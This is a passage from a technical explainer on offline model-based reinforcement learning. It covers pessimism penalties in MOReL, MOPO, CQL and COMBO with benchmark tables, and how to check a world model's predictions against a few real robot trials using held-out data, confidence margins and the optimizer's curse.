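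MOReL's loss depends on how soon the best policy enters a situation that the agent counts as unknown. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the theorem bounds the loss at 121 points if this happens after 50 steps and at 1.3 points if it happens after 500.

Yu and colleagues tested how well pessimistic agents learn a new task. They took recordings of a HalfCheetah robot that had learned to run and changed the reward to require jumping as high as possible. In the ant-angle task, a four-legged robot that had learned to run forwards had to run at a 30-degree angle. CQL, a pessimistic method without a world model, lowers the values of actions that do not appear in the recordings.

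| Task | Best recorded episode | CQL | MOReL | MOPO | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah jump | 1,809 | 741 | 3,229 | 4,017 | 5,309 |
| Ant angle | 2,312 | 2,473 | 2,660 | 2,531 | 2,777 |

On the jumping task, CQL scored below the best recorded episode, while all three model-based methods scored far above it. The differences were much smaller on the other task. These methods differ in more than their pessimism, so the table doesn't isolate how much pessimism reduces performance.

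*MOPO* gives a closer comparison because it also tested the underlying algorithm without the penalty. On the ant-angle task, the penalty raised the average return from 14 to 2,531. On Hopper, with a mixture of data from half-trained and expert policies, the average score was 56.0 without the penalty and 23.7 with it, although the scores without it varied widely. Plain imitation scored 111.9 on the same data. The right amount of caution depends on the task. On the real ANYmal D, too much caution made the robot stand still.

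### Checking predictions against real trials

Real experience provides information that pessimistic assumptions cannot. CureWM used it to add verified failures to the training data, and Chen and colleagues let offline agents collect a small amount of new interaction. Even without retraining, a few real trials can show whether the model's value estimates are good enough to choose a policy.

The engineers would pick a few candidate policies: the one with the highest predicted value, one that behaves much like the recordings, and one that scores well but behaves very differently from them. They would record the model's predictions before the trials and run each policy from the same kinds of starting states as its imagined rollouts. Then they would subtract the real discounted return from the predicted one at several horizons.

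The table shows the result for three policies, without random variation and with $\gamma = 0.99$. The model correctly predicts steady walking, fails to predict a fall after 50 steps, and predicts a reward of 2 per step for kneeling, which actually earns nothing.

| Policy | Overestimate over 15 steps | Over 50 steps | Over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady walking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls after 50 steps | 0 | 0 | 59.8 |
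| Kneels | 28.0 | 79.0 | 198.7 |

A 50-step trial would not have revealed the fall. Comparing overestimation across policies is just as important, because only differences in overestimation can change how the policies rank. If the estimate also includes a critic's value, the engineers should compare the predicted rewards with the real ones separately, to see whether the error comes from the model or the critic.

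They also need recordings that weren't used to train the models, set the penalty or choose the policies. These should be whole episodes, since neighbouring steps in one episode are nearly identical. Yu and colleagues note that researchers often chose the settings for earlier offline methods by running policies in the real environment. The returns from those runs can't also serve as an independent check.

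Held-out recordings can expose a shared smoothing error or a predicted average that never occurs, but not an unmeasured variable or an error that appears only when the policy does something new. In the driving example, a held-out part of the log would contain no skids at high speed, so all the models would pass. If a driver instead follows the fast policy on randomly chosen days, each of those trips has a 30% chance of a skid, and ten such trips on a closed track have a 97% chance of including at least one.

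A few trials are enough to find large errors. If a model predicts that a policy will succeed 90% of the time and it succeeds in only one of five trials, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, because a result that bad would occur in only about one in 2,000 five-trial tests if the model were right. Four successes would be weak evidence either way, because that result is also likely at a success rate of 60%.

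The precision of a return estimate depends on how much returns vary between episodes. The next table assumes a standard deviation of 20 points and roughly normal returns. Its last column gives the highest failure rate that is plausible, at 95% confidence, if no trial fails.

| Trials per policy | 95% margin on the average return | Failure rate still plausible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±25 points | 45% |
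| 10 | ±14 points | 26% |
| 20 | ±9 points | 14% |
| 100 | ±4 points | 3% |

Five trials would probably reveal the 40-point overestimate from the start of this section, but not a 5-point overestimate. Rare failures are harder to find, because a robot that falls in 5% of episodes has a 60% chance of completing ten trials without a fall.

Testing two policies from matched starting states can give a more precise estimate of the difference in their returns. If the returns have a correlation of 0.8 across those states, ten trials of each policy measure the difference to within about 9 points, compared with 19 for unmatched trials.

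Choosing a policy by its trial results brings back the optimizer's curse. If five policies are equally good and each has ten trials, the highest average will be about 7 points too high. The engineers therefore need new trials of the chosen policy to estimate its value, and must repeat the check if they train it further in the model.
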